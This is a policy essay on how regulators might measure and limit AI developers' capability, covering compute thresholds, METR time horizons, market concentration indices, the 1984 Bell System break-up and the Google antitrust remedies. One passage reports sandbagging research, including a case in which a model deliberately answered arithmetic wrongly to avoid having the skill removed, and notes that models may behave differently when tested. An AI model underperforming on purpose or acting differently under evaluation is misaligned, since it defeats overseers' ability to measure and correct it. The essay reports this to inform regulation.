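Legal thresholds on training compute do not count the compute used when a model runs. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer, or try it many times and choose the best answer. In December 2024 the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model at two settings. It scored 76 percent at the lower-compute setting and 88 percent with about 172 times as much compute. The training compute was the same both times. So a training-compute threshold treats a model as equally capable whether its owner spends a dollar or a thousand dollars on each question.

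Running more copies of a model adds to a developer's total capability but not to its training compute. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because chips and software had become better suited to running agents. A count of chips would therefore have understated the growth in the number of copies the industry could run. The benefit of running more copies depends on the task. Ten thousand copies can divide up a search of a very large document, but may be little better than ten at finding a single bug when each step depends on the last.

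Some models are used only inside the company that develops them. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted by Technology's Legal Edge, excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. California's law applies once training begins, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but those summaries are exempt from public records requests. Even invited reviewers can share little of what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the nonprofit a high level of access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated purpose was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair commercial reason, but the redactions also prevent outsiders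 from knowing how far a leading developer's private models are ahead of its public ones.

### What else a regulator could measure

The AI Act already lets the Commission assess capabilities more directly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Benchmarks measure what a model can do regardless of how the developer trained it, so a distilled model would get no special advantage. But a benchmark can't distinguish the best models once they solve nearly all of its tasks. Developers can also train a model on similar questions, which raises its score more than its ability.

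If a high score brought legal duties or a ban, developers would have an incentive to make their models score low. A firm could test its model with too little time or poor tools, or train it to fail on certain topics. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could score low on tests of dangerous knowledge while performing normally on everything else.

Models can also deliberately underperform on tests without being told to. In late 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with documents stating that a score above 50 percent would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. The model deliberately got sums wrong. A legal limit on capability would create a similar situation with higher stakes. A model that can tell a test from real use can behave well in the test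 and differently in real use, so a regulator would also want to examine its ordinary work.

#### Time horizons

The best-known attempt to put capability into natural units is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and then sets AI agents the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve of this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the probability that the model completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which P is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon might need only one hour for a task that takes a skilled person ten.

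The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. For 80 percent reliability, the formula gives *t* = *h* / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent has a 4-hour horizon at 80 percent. A legal threshold would have to specify the success rate.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it had reached 27 hours for public models by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. At that rate, models would reach a legal threshold set at twice the best current model's horizon in less than four months.

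METR needed harder tasks because its existing ones could no longer reliably measure the most capable models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, said she did not take the specific number literally. From May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing tasks. Changing the tasks, however, can change the estimates for existing models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR expanded its task set in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, although the models themselves had not changed. If a legal limit had been based on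 these estimates, such a revision could have moved a developer from comfortably under the limit to over it.

The tasks may also be a poor match for real work. They are mostly software problems that a computer can mark, and METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's data with horizons that OpenAI and Google had measured on their own internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the METR-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own. Some of that gap may come from extrapolating METR's results to models it had not tested, but the gap is still too large for a regulator to ignore.

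#### Revenue, users and chips

Revenue is easy to audit, and SB 53 already uses it. Revenue measures what customers pay for, so it misses internal use and depends on prices. TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'* reported that Anthropic earned more revenue than any rival in July 2026 while selling less at higher prices.

Accounting choices can shift reported revenue by billions of dollars. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter comparison *AI*, put annual revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI in November 2026. Other press reports put OpenAI nearer $50 billion. The higher OpenAI figure counts sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's share of the two firms' combined revenue is 54 percent if OpenAI's revenue is $70 billion and 62 percent if it is $50 billion.

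Counting users shows how many people depend on a system. OpenAI has around a billion, according to Epoch AI. But a student who asks one question a week counts the same as an engineer running a hundred agents, and people who use several chatbots appear in each company's total. A firm that wanted to look small could also sell through other companies' apps, so that the users would be counted in those companies' totals.

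Chips are harder to hide, and they support everything else a developer does, but it is hard to decide whose they are. Five large cloud and internet companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. A limit on ownership would therefore miss two of the three developers with the strongest public models.

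Compute used is a better guide to what a developer can do, although outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose their chips, so the group works from electricity capacity and spending. It converts each type of chip into H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds, which are only a rough guide to performance on real work. Spending figures provide a partial check on the estimates. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's computing bill between July and September 2026 at almost $10 billion.

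### The same industry on five measures

An antitrust agency would use such figures to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared percentage shares. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are the best starting point.

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% |
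| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% |

Squaring the shares and adding them gives 809 + 668 + 377 + 264 + 101, or about 2,220. That is above the US agencies' threshold of 1,800, as it would be for any five firms that together hold the whole market.

These five use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total in operation at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI has 11 percent of that total, and the five together have 38 percent. The rest runs other companies' models and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media. The five companies' squared shares add up to only 325. If no other user is bigger than SpaceXAI, all other users can add at most about 240 to that sum.

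The published ownership shares are enough to set a minimum for the index. Google has about 25 percent and Meta about 10, which leaves 36 percent for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The index is lowest if those three hold 12 percent each, so it is at least 625 + 100 + 3 × 144, or roughly 1,160.

Contracts for future compute look very different. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the investor newsletter AIStockWire, counts $730 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic, with Microsoft and Meta far behind. That gives an HHI of about 4,030. Google accounts for little of the total because it mostly uses its own chips. The figures are uncertain, and Parekh puts Anthropic ahead, with $895 billion to OpenAI's $750 billion.

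*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives annual revenue rates of $65 billion for Anthropic and just over $40 billion for OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Google and Meta do not report comparable figures, so the comparison covers only these two companies.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used, end of 2025 | World | OpenAI, 11% | 325 to about 560 |
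| Compute owned, end of 2025 | World | Google, 25% | At least 1,160 |
| Compute used, end of 2025 | Five developers | OpenAI, 28% | 2,220 |
| Signed compute contracts, November 2026 | All buyers counted | OpenAI, 47% | 4,030 |
| Annual revenue, summer 2026 | Two developers | Anthropic, 62% | 5,280 |

The highest figure is at least nine times the lowest. Some of that gap reflects real differences between the measures, but much of it comes from deciding which firms are in the market. Including more firms would lower the revenue figure a lot. If three other firms earned $15 billion each, a number invented for illustration, the revenue figure would be about 2,890.

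The choice of which compute to count could decide a merger case. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to merge. If the US agencies counted only compute used by the five developers, they would presume the deal unlawful, because it would add 1,105 points to the concentration index and create a firm with a 48 percent share. No presumption would apply if they counted compute used worldwide, since the deal would add 162 points, the index would stay far below 1,800, and the new firm would have 18 percent. A court would look for a market in which customers buy something, and would probably prefer revenue to either measure. A regulator worried about capability would have more reason to choose compute used by the five developers, but would then have to justify leaving out the other 62 percent of the world's supply.

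The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Google DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, and nobody outside Google can rule out the top of that range. At that level, with the others unchanged, DeepMind would become the leader with a 36 percent share, and the index would be about 2,450.

The HHI also doesn't show which company leads. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 70 percent of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, for an index of 5,800. By the following summer, Anthropic had 62 percent and the index had fallen to 5,280. OpenAI's loss of the lead in about eight months is better evidence of how secure its position was than the small drop in the index.

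### Why benchmark scores cannot become market shares

An HHI has to be computed from proxies rather than from capability itself, because it uses each firm's share of a total, and benchmark scores have no meaningful total. If two models each solve the same 90 problems out of 100, together they still solve 90. Dollars and chips can be added across firms because, if the accounts are accurate, no two firms count the same one.

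If each model's share were calculated by dividing its score by the sum of the scores, the result would depend on how the test reports them. Two models that score 98 and 95 percent would have nearly equal shares, 50.8 and 49.2 percent, even though the second makes two and a half times as many mistakes. If the test reported the same answers as a ratio of right to wrong, the scores would be 49 and 19, and the shares would be 72 and 28 percent.

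Indices that combine many benchmarks also usually have an arbitrary zero point, so shares calculated from their scores depend on where zero is set. The Celsius scale has an arbitrary zero too, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Parekh's scoreboard gives the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI 174 points each. If a third developer's model had 150, the shares would be 35, 35 and 30 percent. Subtracting 140 from every score would keep the gaps between the models the same but change the shares to 44, 44 and 13 percent.

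Time horizons look more promising because they are measured in hours and have a true zero, but they can't be meaningfully added. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task. Equal ratios don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

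A regulator could use capability scores to rank models or to set a limit on any one system, since neither use requires adding scores together. To limit a developer's share of the industry, it would have to count something that can be added, most likely chips.

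## The break-up of the Bell System

A court can also shrink a firm by dividing it, without setting a numerical limit. This last happened to a very large US monopolist in 1984, when AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. AT&T and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, ran most of the country's telephones and owned Bell Labs, whose researchers had invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. If breaking up a company damages its technical ability, the damage should be visible in this case.

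### Opening the patents in 1956

The Bell System's local companies served 82 percent of American telephones in 1973, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint*, which began the case that led to the break-up. Bell's Long Lines department carried calls between cities, and its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) puts Bell's 1974 revenue at 1.7 percent of US GDP, a larger share than Apple's in 2020.

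The government had first tried to split Bell in 1949, with a suit to make AT&T sell Western Electric. AT&T settled in 1956 through a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. The company kept Western Electric, but it had to license all its existing patents royalty-free. It also had to stay within regulated communications, which kept it out of the computer market.

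Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied the effect of the free patents by comparing how much later inventors built on Bell's patents and on matched patents from other companies. The decree led to a lasting increase in follow-on inventions, but only outside telecommunications. In the working-paper version (2017), they put the increase at 17 percent and traced most of it to young and small companies.

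The pattern probably arose because Bell still controlled the telephone network. Bell's local companies bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric, so a company that used a Bell patent to make telephone exchanges had few possible customers, while one that used a patent to make computer parts could sell them to anyone.

An order to license a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be a rough AI equivalent of the 1956 decree, though it would probably transfer more. Bell's patents were already public, so competitors gained only the right to use them for free. Weights are secret, and a firm that receives them has a working model. Such an order would spread capability without taking any away from the original developer.

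### What was separated from what

In November 1974, the Department of Justice sued again. It accused Bell of obstructing rival long-distance carriers that needed to connect to its local networks, and of keeping other companies' telephones and equipment off those networks. It asked the court to make AT&T sell Western Electric and to separate some or all of the long-distance business from the local companies.

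The case barely moved until 1978, when Judge Harold Greene took it over. The trial opened in 1981. The Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration pressed the head of the antitrust division, William Baxter, to settle, and he replied that he would litigate "to the eyeballs". AT&T agreed to a break-up on 8 January 1982. Greene then had to decide whether the deal was in the public interest, and he received more than 600 comments on it, according to his opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*. He approved an amended settlement that August and the detailed reorganisation plan a year later (Congressional Research Service, 1984). The companies separated on 1 January 1984, just over nine years after the government sued.

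AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. It gave up its 22 local companies, which became seven independent regional companies, soon known as the Baby Bells. AT&T shareholders received stock in all seven. The government had wanted AT&T to sell Western Electric since 1949 but did not get that sale.

Baxter theorized that the local network was the bottleneck. Every long-distance call had to begin and end on a local line, so a company that owned both could favour its own long-distance service. A local company with no long-distance business would have no reason to favour any carrier. The *Modification of Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982) therefore barred the Baby Bells from long distance, equipment manufacturing and information services. It also required them to give every long-distance carrier connections equal in type,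 quality and price to those they gave AT&T, a duty known as equal access.

The decree treated knowledge differently from buildings and wires. A facility that AT&T and a local company shared went to the local company if that company used it more. But AT&T had to give the local companies "rights to technical information", which covered patents, trade secrets, designs and training methods, and AT&T could keep using the same information. Until September 1987, AT&T also had to supply any research and development that the local companies needed to meet their obligations. Part of Bell Labs became Bellcore, a laboratory that the seven regional companies owned jointly.

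Greene's court supervised the decree for twelve years. *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2001) reports that the Baby Bells filed 35 to 40 requests a year for exemptions from the restrictions, and that by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old. Greene had to decide whether writing software for a telephone exchange counted as manufacturing. Later the parties had to work out whether an internet connection to a computer in another state was a long-distance call. Congress ended the decree in 1996 and replaced it with new rules.

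### Patents after the break-up

Watzinger and Schnitzer used patent records to test how the break-up affected innovation. They identified 232 narrow fields of technology in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, and compared them with 6,144 fields in the same broader categories where Bell had been less active. Patenting followed a similar trend in both groups through the 1970s, but rose faster in Bell's fields after the break-up was announced in 1982.

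The difference was 14.2 extra patents a year in each of 75 categories, or about 1,065 a year in total, an increase of 19 percent (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 31 percent). Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase, and companies that already held patents accounted for 63 percent of it. The new patents also covered a wider range of technical approaches.

Patent counts can rise because companies hire more lawyers, so Watzinger and Schnitzer also looked at research spending. Among telecommunications companies unconnected with Bell, this spending rose from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent. American software patents became easier to get around the same time, but leaving out software and data patents only lowered the estimate to 16 percent.

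Bell itself patented less. To estimate how much it would have patented if it had stayed whole, the two economists built an artificial Bell from companies whose earlier patenting had followed a similar path: 49 percent IBM, 40 percent Kodak and 11 percent General Electric. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this comparison, a drop of 24 percent. Yet they filed about 16 more a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations. The government dropped its break-up case against IBM on the day AT&T settled. If that freed IBM to invest more, the comparison overstates what an intact Bell would have patented, and the real decline was smaller than 24 percent.

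The break-up helped outside equipment makers. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. Its competitors had been able to use Bell's older patents since 1956, and after the break-up they could also sell more of their equipment to the Bell companies.

### The case against the break-up

Crandall accepts that competition grew after 1984 but thinks the government could have achieved it at lower cost. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from 90 percent in 1984 to 65 percent in 1990. Canada opened its long-distance market in late 1992 with equal access but no break-up, and by mid-1999 the established companies' share there had also fallen to 65 percent. Britain required neither equal access nor a break-up, and British Telecom still had about 73 percent after fourteen years. On this evidence, equal access produced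 the competition, and dividing the company was "overkill".

The Canadian comparison is good evidence about long distance, though two of the main entrants, AT&T Canada and Sprint Canada, had ties to American carriers already experienced in competing. It is weaker evidence about equipment, because equal access would not have given Bell's local companies any reason to stop buying from Western Electric while they had the same owner. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that the break-up affected patenting across all of Bell's fields, and they point out that regulators had already spent decades trying to control Bell's conduct. But those regulators had not imposed equal access, so the patent study cannot show how much equal access alone would have achieved.

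Crandall argues more broadly that structural remedies have mostly failed. He reviewed 423 successful government monopolisation cases from 1890 to 1996 and found 95 with structural remedies, of which 63 involved a divestiture or the dissolution of an organisation. Most of those 63 undid mergers or shut down trade associations and other bodies that rivals had used to fix prices. Only three divided a single firm that had gained its power without mergers or conspiracy: AT&T, IBM's punch-card business and a Kansas City newspaper company that had to sell its broadcasting stations.

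He then studied the best-known cases for signs of lower prices or higher output and found few outside the telephone industry. By the time the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, competitors using new oilfields already supplied nearly 70 percent of the country's fuel oil. After the courts made the Hollywood studios sell their cinemas, ticket prices rose 36 percent between 1948 and 1958, while overall consumer prices rose 20 percent. Television was drawing audiences away from cinemas at the time, which should have pushed ticket prices down.

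Crandall had been a consultant to Microsoft, which was then fighting a break-up order that an appeals court soon overturned. His evidence still deserves attention, but it supports a narrower conclusion than his title. He admits that data on the older cases are thin, so his failure to find a benefit does not show there was none. Watzinger and Schnitzer report that patents in oil-related fields rose by 15 percent after the Standard Oil break-up. That result is also shaky, because they identified oil-related fields from patents filed in the 1930s, which favours fields where oil research had since grown.

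One of Crandall's cases bears directly on AI developers, most of which have grown mainly from within. In 1953, a judge found that United Shoe Machinery had monopolised its market but refused to divide the company into three, because it made all its machines in one plant. Older trusts were easy to divide because they had once been separate companies. Bell's local companies were also separate corporations with their own territories, managers and accounts, so the 1984 break-up could follow existing divisions.

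#### Bell Labs and the mergers

Many people feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs, and the laboratory did eventually decline. AT&T spun off its equipment business in 1996 as Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs with it. Lucent shrank after the telecommunications crash of 2001 and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. In 2008 the merged company was withdrawing from basic physics, and Nokia now owns what remains of the laboratory.

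It is hard to say how much of this the break-up caused. Before 1984, Bell's local companies paid AT&T for continuous research under long-term contracts and could recover the cost from telephone subscribers. The decree ended those contracts, and a laboratory that has to justify its spending to a company facing competition will probably do less research with no product in view. But the damage was slow. AT&T's research budget rose from about $2 billion at the break-up to $2.7 billion in 1988, and the Labs still spent a tenth of their share on basic research. The patent study ends in 1990, too early to show the later decline. Work at the Labs between 1982 and 1990 led to four Nobel prizes, as Watzinger and Schnitzer note, but one was for a discovery made in 1982, before the companies separated.

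The companies also recombined. SBC, one of the seven regional companies, bought two of the others in the late 1990s, then bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name. In 2006 it bought a third. Two more had become part of Verizon by 2000, and the last belongs to Lumen. The 1982 decree had barred AT&T from buying a regional company but allowed the regional companies to merge with one another. Congress cancelled the decree before most of these deals.

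The break-up gave other companies about twenty years in which they had a chance to get established, so the later mergers don't prove that it failed. The Baby Bells had also rarely competed with one another, since each had its own region, and by 2005 customers could make long-distance calls on mobile phones. But if the aim had been to keep any one company from becoming too powerful, the break-up would have needed a permanent ban on recombining.

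### Dividing an AI developer

The Bell break-up was vertical, meaning it separated businesses at different levels of the same industry. The AI equivalent would be to separate a model developer from the cloud or chip business that supplies it. Google could be split that way, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not, because they own very little of the compute they use. To divide either of them, a court would have to split it horizontally into two developers that do the same thing.

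Some of a developer's assets would be fairly easy to divide. A court could assign half the chips and half the contracts for rented compute to each successor. It could divide business customers by contract and let individual users choose a successor. Staff would be harder to divide, because a court can allocate their jobs but cannot make them stay, and a few dozen researchers may matter more than the next thousand employees.

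The model itself would not have to be divided, because a complete copy of its weights costs almost nothing to make. The same is true of the training code, the data and the records of past experiments. A judge would have to decide whether both successors get the weights or only one does. If only one got them, the other would have chips and staff but nothing to sell until it had trained its own model. The judge could require the first company to supply the second in the meantime, as AT&T had to supply research until 1987, but the second would then depend on its main competitor.

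Giving both successors a copy of the model is simpler and would do a lot for competition. Each Baby Bell inherited a local monopoly, whereas the two AI companies would offer the same model to the same customers from the first day. Unless they colluded, prices would probably fall towards the cost of running the model.

Each successor would have about half the original developer's total capability, but its best system would be as capable as the original developer's best. Thieves could target either company's premises, and a government that wanted to restrict the model's use would have to deal with two boards.

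### The effect on the next model

A break-up could do more to limit the models that the successors train afterwards. Under the 2020 scaling relation, with its exponent of about 0.05, halving the compute multiplies a model's loss by

2^0.05 ≈ 1.035

which is an increase of about 3.5 percent. A model that used to give the right next word a one in 8 chance on average would give it about one in 8.6.

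The loss of compute can also be expressed as a delay. Suppose a developer's compute doubles every *n* months, so that at month *t* it has

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(t/n)

Half of that is C(0) × 2^((t − n)/n), which is what the whole company had *n* months earlier. Splitting a developer in two therefore sets each half back by *n* months. Splitting it into *k* equal parts sets each part back by *n* × log₂ *k* months. World AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and with that figure the results are:

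| Equal parts | Increase in loss | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5% | 7 months |
| 4 | 7.2% | 14 months |
| 8 | 11.0% | 21 months |

These effects are small for such a drastic remedy, and the delay happens only once. If each half's compute keeps doubling every seven months, each half still reaches every level of capability that the whole company would have reached, but seven months later.

The legal process would take longer than the delay it produced. AT&T needed almost two years to carry out a break-up it had already agreed to. Over 24 months, compute that doubles every seven months grows nearly elevenfold. If an AI developer were split in half after that period, each half would have over five times as much compute as the whole company had when it signed the settlement. Nine years of litigation would allow time for fifteen doublings, though growth may not last that long.

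A break-up would do more to change a developer's position among its rivals, but the change might not be the one intended. By Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI used the most compute of five developers, about 10 percent more than Google DeepMind. If a court had split OpenAI evenly, each half would have had about 870,000 H100 equivalents and ranked below Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The HHI for the group would have fallen from about 2,220 to 1,815. But Google DeepMind would then have led the next developer by 33 percent, a worse outcome for someone who worries mainly about one developer getting far ahead.

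### What the arithmetic leaves out

The arithmetic assumes that each half can put half the original compute into training. But developers also use compute to serve customers and to run the experiments that show which training methods work. If the customers divide evenly, so does the compute needed to serve them. The compute needed for experiments may not, because two companies that want the same answer must each run the experiments to get it.

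Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 40 to serve customers, 20 for experiments and 40 to train its next model. After the split, each half has 50 units and needs 20 for its customers. If it still runs all 20 units of experiments, it has 10 left for training, a quarter of the original amount, so its loss rises by 7.2 percent and its delay is 14 months instead of seven. It could instead cut its experiments to 10 units and train with 20, but it would learn less about how to use the training compute.

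Some of the duplication would be useful, because two research groups would try different ideas, as telecommunications companies did after 1984. Duplication would be most wasteful at first, while both groups still had the same plans.

Serving customers could also take up more of each half's compute. If competition between the halves cut prices, people would use the models more, and each half would earn less from each use. It would then have fewer chips for training and less money to buy new ones. Suppose each half's compute doubled every nine months instead of every seven. After three years, it would be about 15 months behind where the whole company would have been, and the gap would keep growing. This slowdown could limit capability more than the split itself, but it might not happen, because investors might put more money into two promising companies than into one.

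Loss is also a poor guide to what users would notice, so 3.5 percent may understate the effect. Measuring the delay in months avoids that problem but ignores improvements in training methods. If dividing the research staff slowed those improvements, each half would fall further behind than the table shows, though less so if staff moved between the halves and took ideas with them.

The compute for a single very large training run may also be hard to divide. A developer with one data centre resembles United Shoe, which had one plant. If a court split the developer in two, it could let the halves take turns using the data centre, but they would have to share a schedule and an operator, and they would learn a good deal about each other's plans.

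Most of the gain from the Bell break-up appeared in the rest of the industry, which none of these calculations covers. Outsiders invented more after 1984 because Bell had been keeping them out of the network. If an AI developer were blocking its rivals from something they needed, a break-up that gave them access might likewise speed up the whole field. That would suit someone worried about monopoly but not someone who wanted to slow AI down. If the developer were ahead only because it had trained a better model, splitting it would not give outsiders access to anything they had been denied, and the Bell case gives little reason to expect a similar increase in invention.

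## The Google cases and the courts' refusal to order break-ups

AT&T agreed to its break-up in 1982. If a firm fights instead, the government must prove that the firm broke the law and then persuade the judge that the violation justifies a break-up. Since 2020, US enforcers have sought break-ups in cases against Google's search business, Google's advertising technology and Meta. They proved illegal monopolies in both Google cases and lost the Meta case, and no judge has ordered a break-up in any of the three.

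### The Microsoft standard

The legal standard comes from the Microsoft case. In June 2000, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for the Windows operating system and one for the rest of its software. He had found that Microsoft protected its Windows monopoly by shutting out Netscape, whose browser might one day have let the same programs run on any operating system. A year later, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the central finding of monopolisation but threw out the break-up order.

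Jackson had held no hearing on the remedy and had barely explained it, and the appeals court had rejected some of the violations behind it. A more careful judge could avoid those mistakes, but the court's requirement on causation would be harder to satisfy. To prove a violation, the government needs to show only that the conduct was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly. Nobody can know how Netscape would have developed if Microsoft had left it alone, and a stricter test would reward monopolists for eliminating rivals early. For a break-up, though, the court wanted clearer evidence that the conduct had actually contributed significantly to creating or preserving the monopoly, because if Microsoft would have dominated anyway, banning the conduct would be enough.

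The court also asked whether a judge could divide Microsoft, which had grown as a single company, as easily as a firm assembled through mergers. The question went unanswered because the Bush administration stopped seeking a break-up in September 2001. The government settled for rules on Microsoft's conduct, including a duty to disclose technical information to makers of rival software. Judges have since read the Microsoft decisions to mean that a more drastic remedy needs a stronger causal link.

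The 2001 decision also set out how a firm can defend its conduct by pointing to benefits. The government must first show harm to competition, not just to one competitor. The firm may then offer a justification, such as a better product or lower costs. If the evidence supports that justification, the government must rebut it or show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Part of Microsoft's browser design passed this test. Windows sometimes opened Microsoft's browser even when the user had chosen another one, but Microsoft gave technical reasons that the government did not rebut. Microsoft lost on another part of the design. It had mixed the browser's code into Windows, so that deleting the browser's files would damage the operating system, and it offered no good reason for doing so.

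An AI developer would probably do well under this test if the complaint concerned the model itself, since a better model is the kind of benefit the test protects. It could also defend building its assistant into its own office software if the assistant worked better that way. A contract that paid phone makers to keep a rival's assistant off their phones would be much harder to defend.

### Google's search contracts

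The first Google case, which the Department of Justice and 11 states filed in October 2020, was about contracts. At the time, nearly 90 percent of US search queries went to Google, up from 80 percent in 2009. Microsoft's Bing was second with 6 percent. The Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) cites these figures from Judge Amit Mehta's findings.

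Google paid Apple, Samsung, Verizon and other companies over $26 billion a year to make it the only preset search engine on their devices and browsers. Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) describes this as paying companies not to do business with Google's competitors.

In August 2024, Mehta ruled that the contracts were illegal. They covered about half of all US queries, and he found that they kept rivals from getting the data they needed to improve. Search engines are improved using data on what people type and which results they choose, so an engine with more users gets better. That attracts more users and advertisers, and the extra revenue helps pay for the next round of default contracts. An engine with few users has less data and revenue, which makes it harder to improve and attract more users. Microsoft's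 Edge browser, which uses Bing by default on Windows computers, provided some direct evidence of this. The extra queries helped Microsoft improve Bing on those computers until it was nearly as good as Google.

Mehta also found that the payments discouraged new competitors. Apple had the means to build its own search engine but earned a great deal by not doing so, and venture capitalists treated search as a "no fly zone".

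Google argued that the contracts let browsers work as soon as a customer switched on a device, led people to search more, paid for better browsers and kept phones secure. Mehta accepted none of these justifications, mainly because Google could not show that the benefits required exclusivity. Apple, for example, could ship a working browser with a default search engine even if its contract did not shut out other search engines.

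### The request for a sale of Chrome

In November 2024, the government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and to ban payments for default placement. It also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including a non-voting stake of about 14 percent in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale could lower its value and make it harder to raise money.

In March 2025 the Department of Justice dropped its demand that Google sell its stake in Anthropic, saying that a forced sale might have unintended effects in a changing field. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's new AI investments. The sale was the part of the case most directly aimed at one company's control over AI, but it would have done little to limit capability. Google would have lost a financial interest in a competitor, but both companies would have kept their models, staff and chips, and Anthropic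 could still have rented computing power from Google.

Mehta announced his decision on 2 September 2025, after a three-week hearing. He refused to order the sale of Chrome because he found the causal link between Google's contracts and its monopoly too weak, though he considered it stronger than the link in the Microsoft case. The contracts had "significantly contributed" to the monopoly but were not its only cause, and Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions. He also doubted that Chrome would remain as good under another owner, because it relied so much on Google's engineers and systems.

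Suppose an AI developer has 80 percent of sales. Half of its customers came through illegal exclusive contracts with phone makers, and the other half chose its model because it was the best. Google's contracts also covered about half of a market for over a decade, but Judge Mehta thought that was not enough to justify a forced sale. A judge who followed his reasoning would probably cancel the developer's contracts without breaking up the company.

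### What Mehta ordered instead

Google may still pay to be the default search engine, but it can no longer demand exclusivity. Its partners must be free to change the default every year and to set a different one for some purposes, such as private browsing. The same ban on exclusive deals covers Gemini, Google's AI assistant. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Judge Mehta also refused to make Google show users a screen for choosing a search engine.

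Google must also share some of its data with "Qualified Competitors", companies that meet privacy and security standards and have a plan to compete in search. They get a single snapshot of parts of Google's web index, plus some of its data on what users do. For five years, they can also buy Google's search results and text ads to show on their own pages. A competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its queries in the first year, and this limit then falls to encourage competitors to build their own engines. The remedies last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*.

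Mehta limited the data Google must share because he wanted both Google and its competitors to keep innovating. Google does not have to share data that comes largely from its own engineering, and competitors must pay for what they receive. The order is meant to narrow Google's lead by improving other search engines without making Google's worse. An equivalent order against an AI developer might cover records of how people use its model, but not the model's weights.

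#### The effect of generative AI

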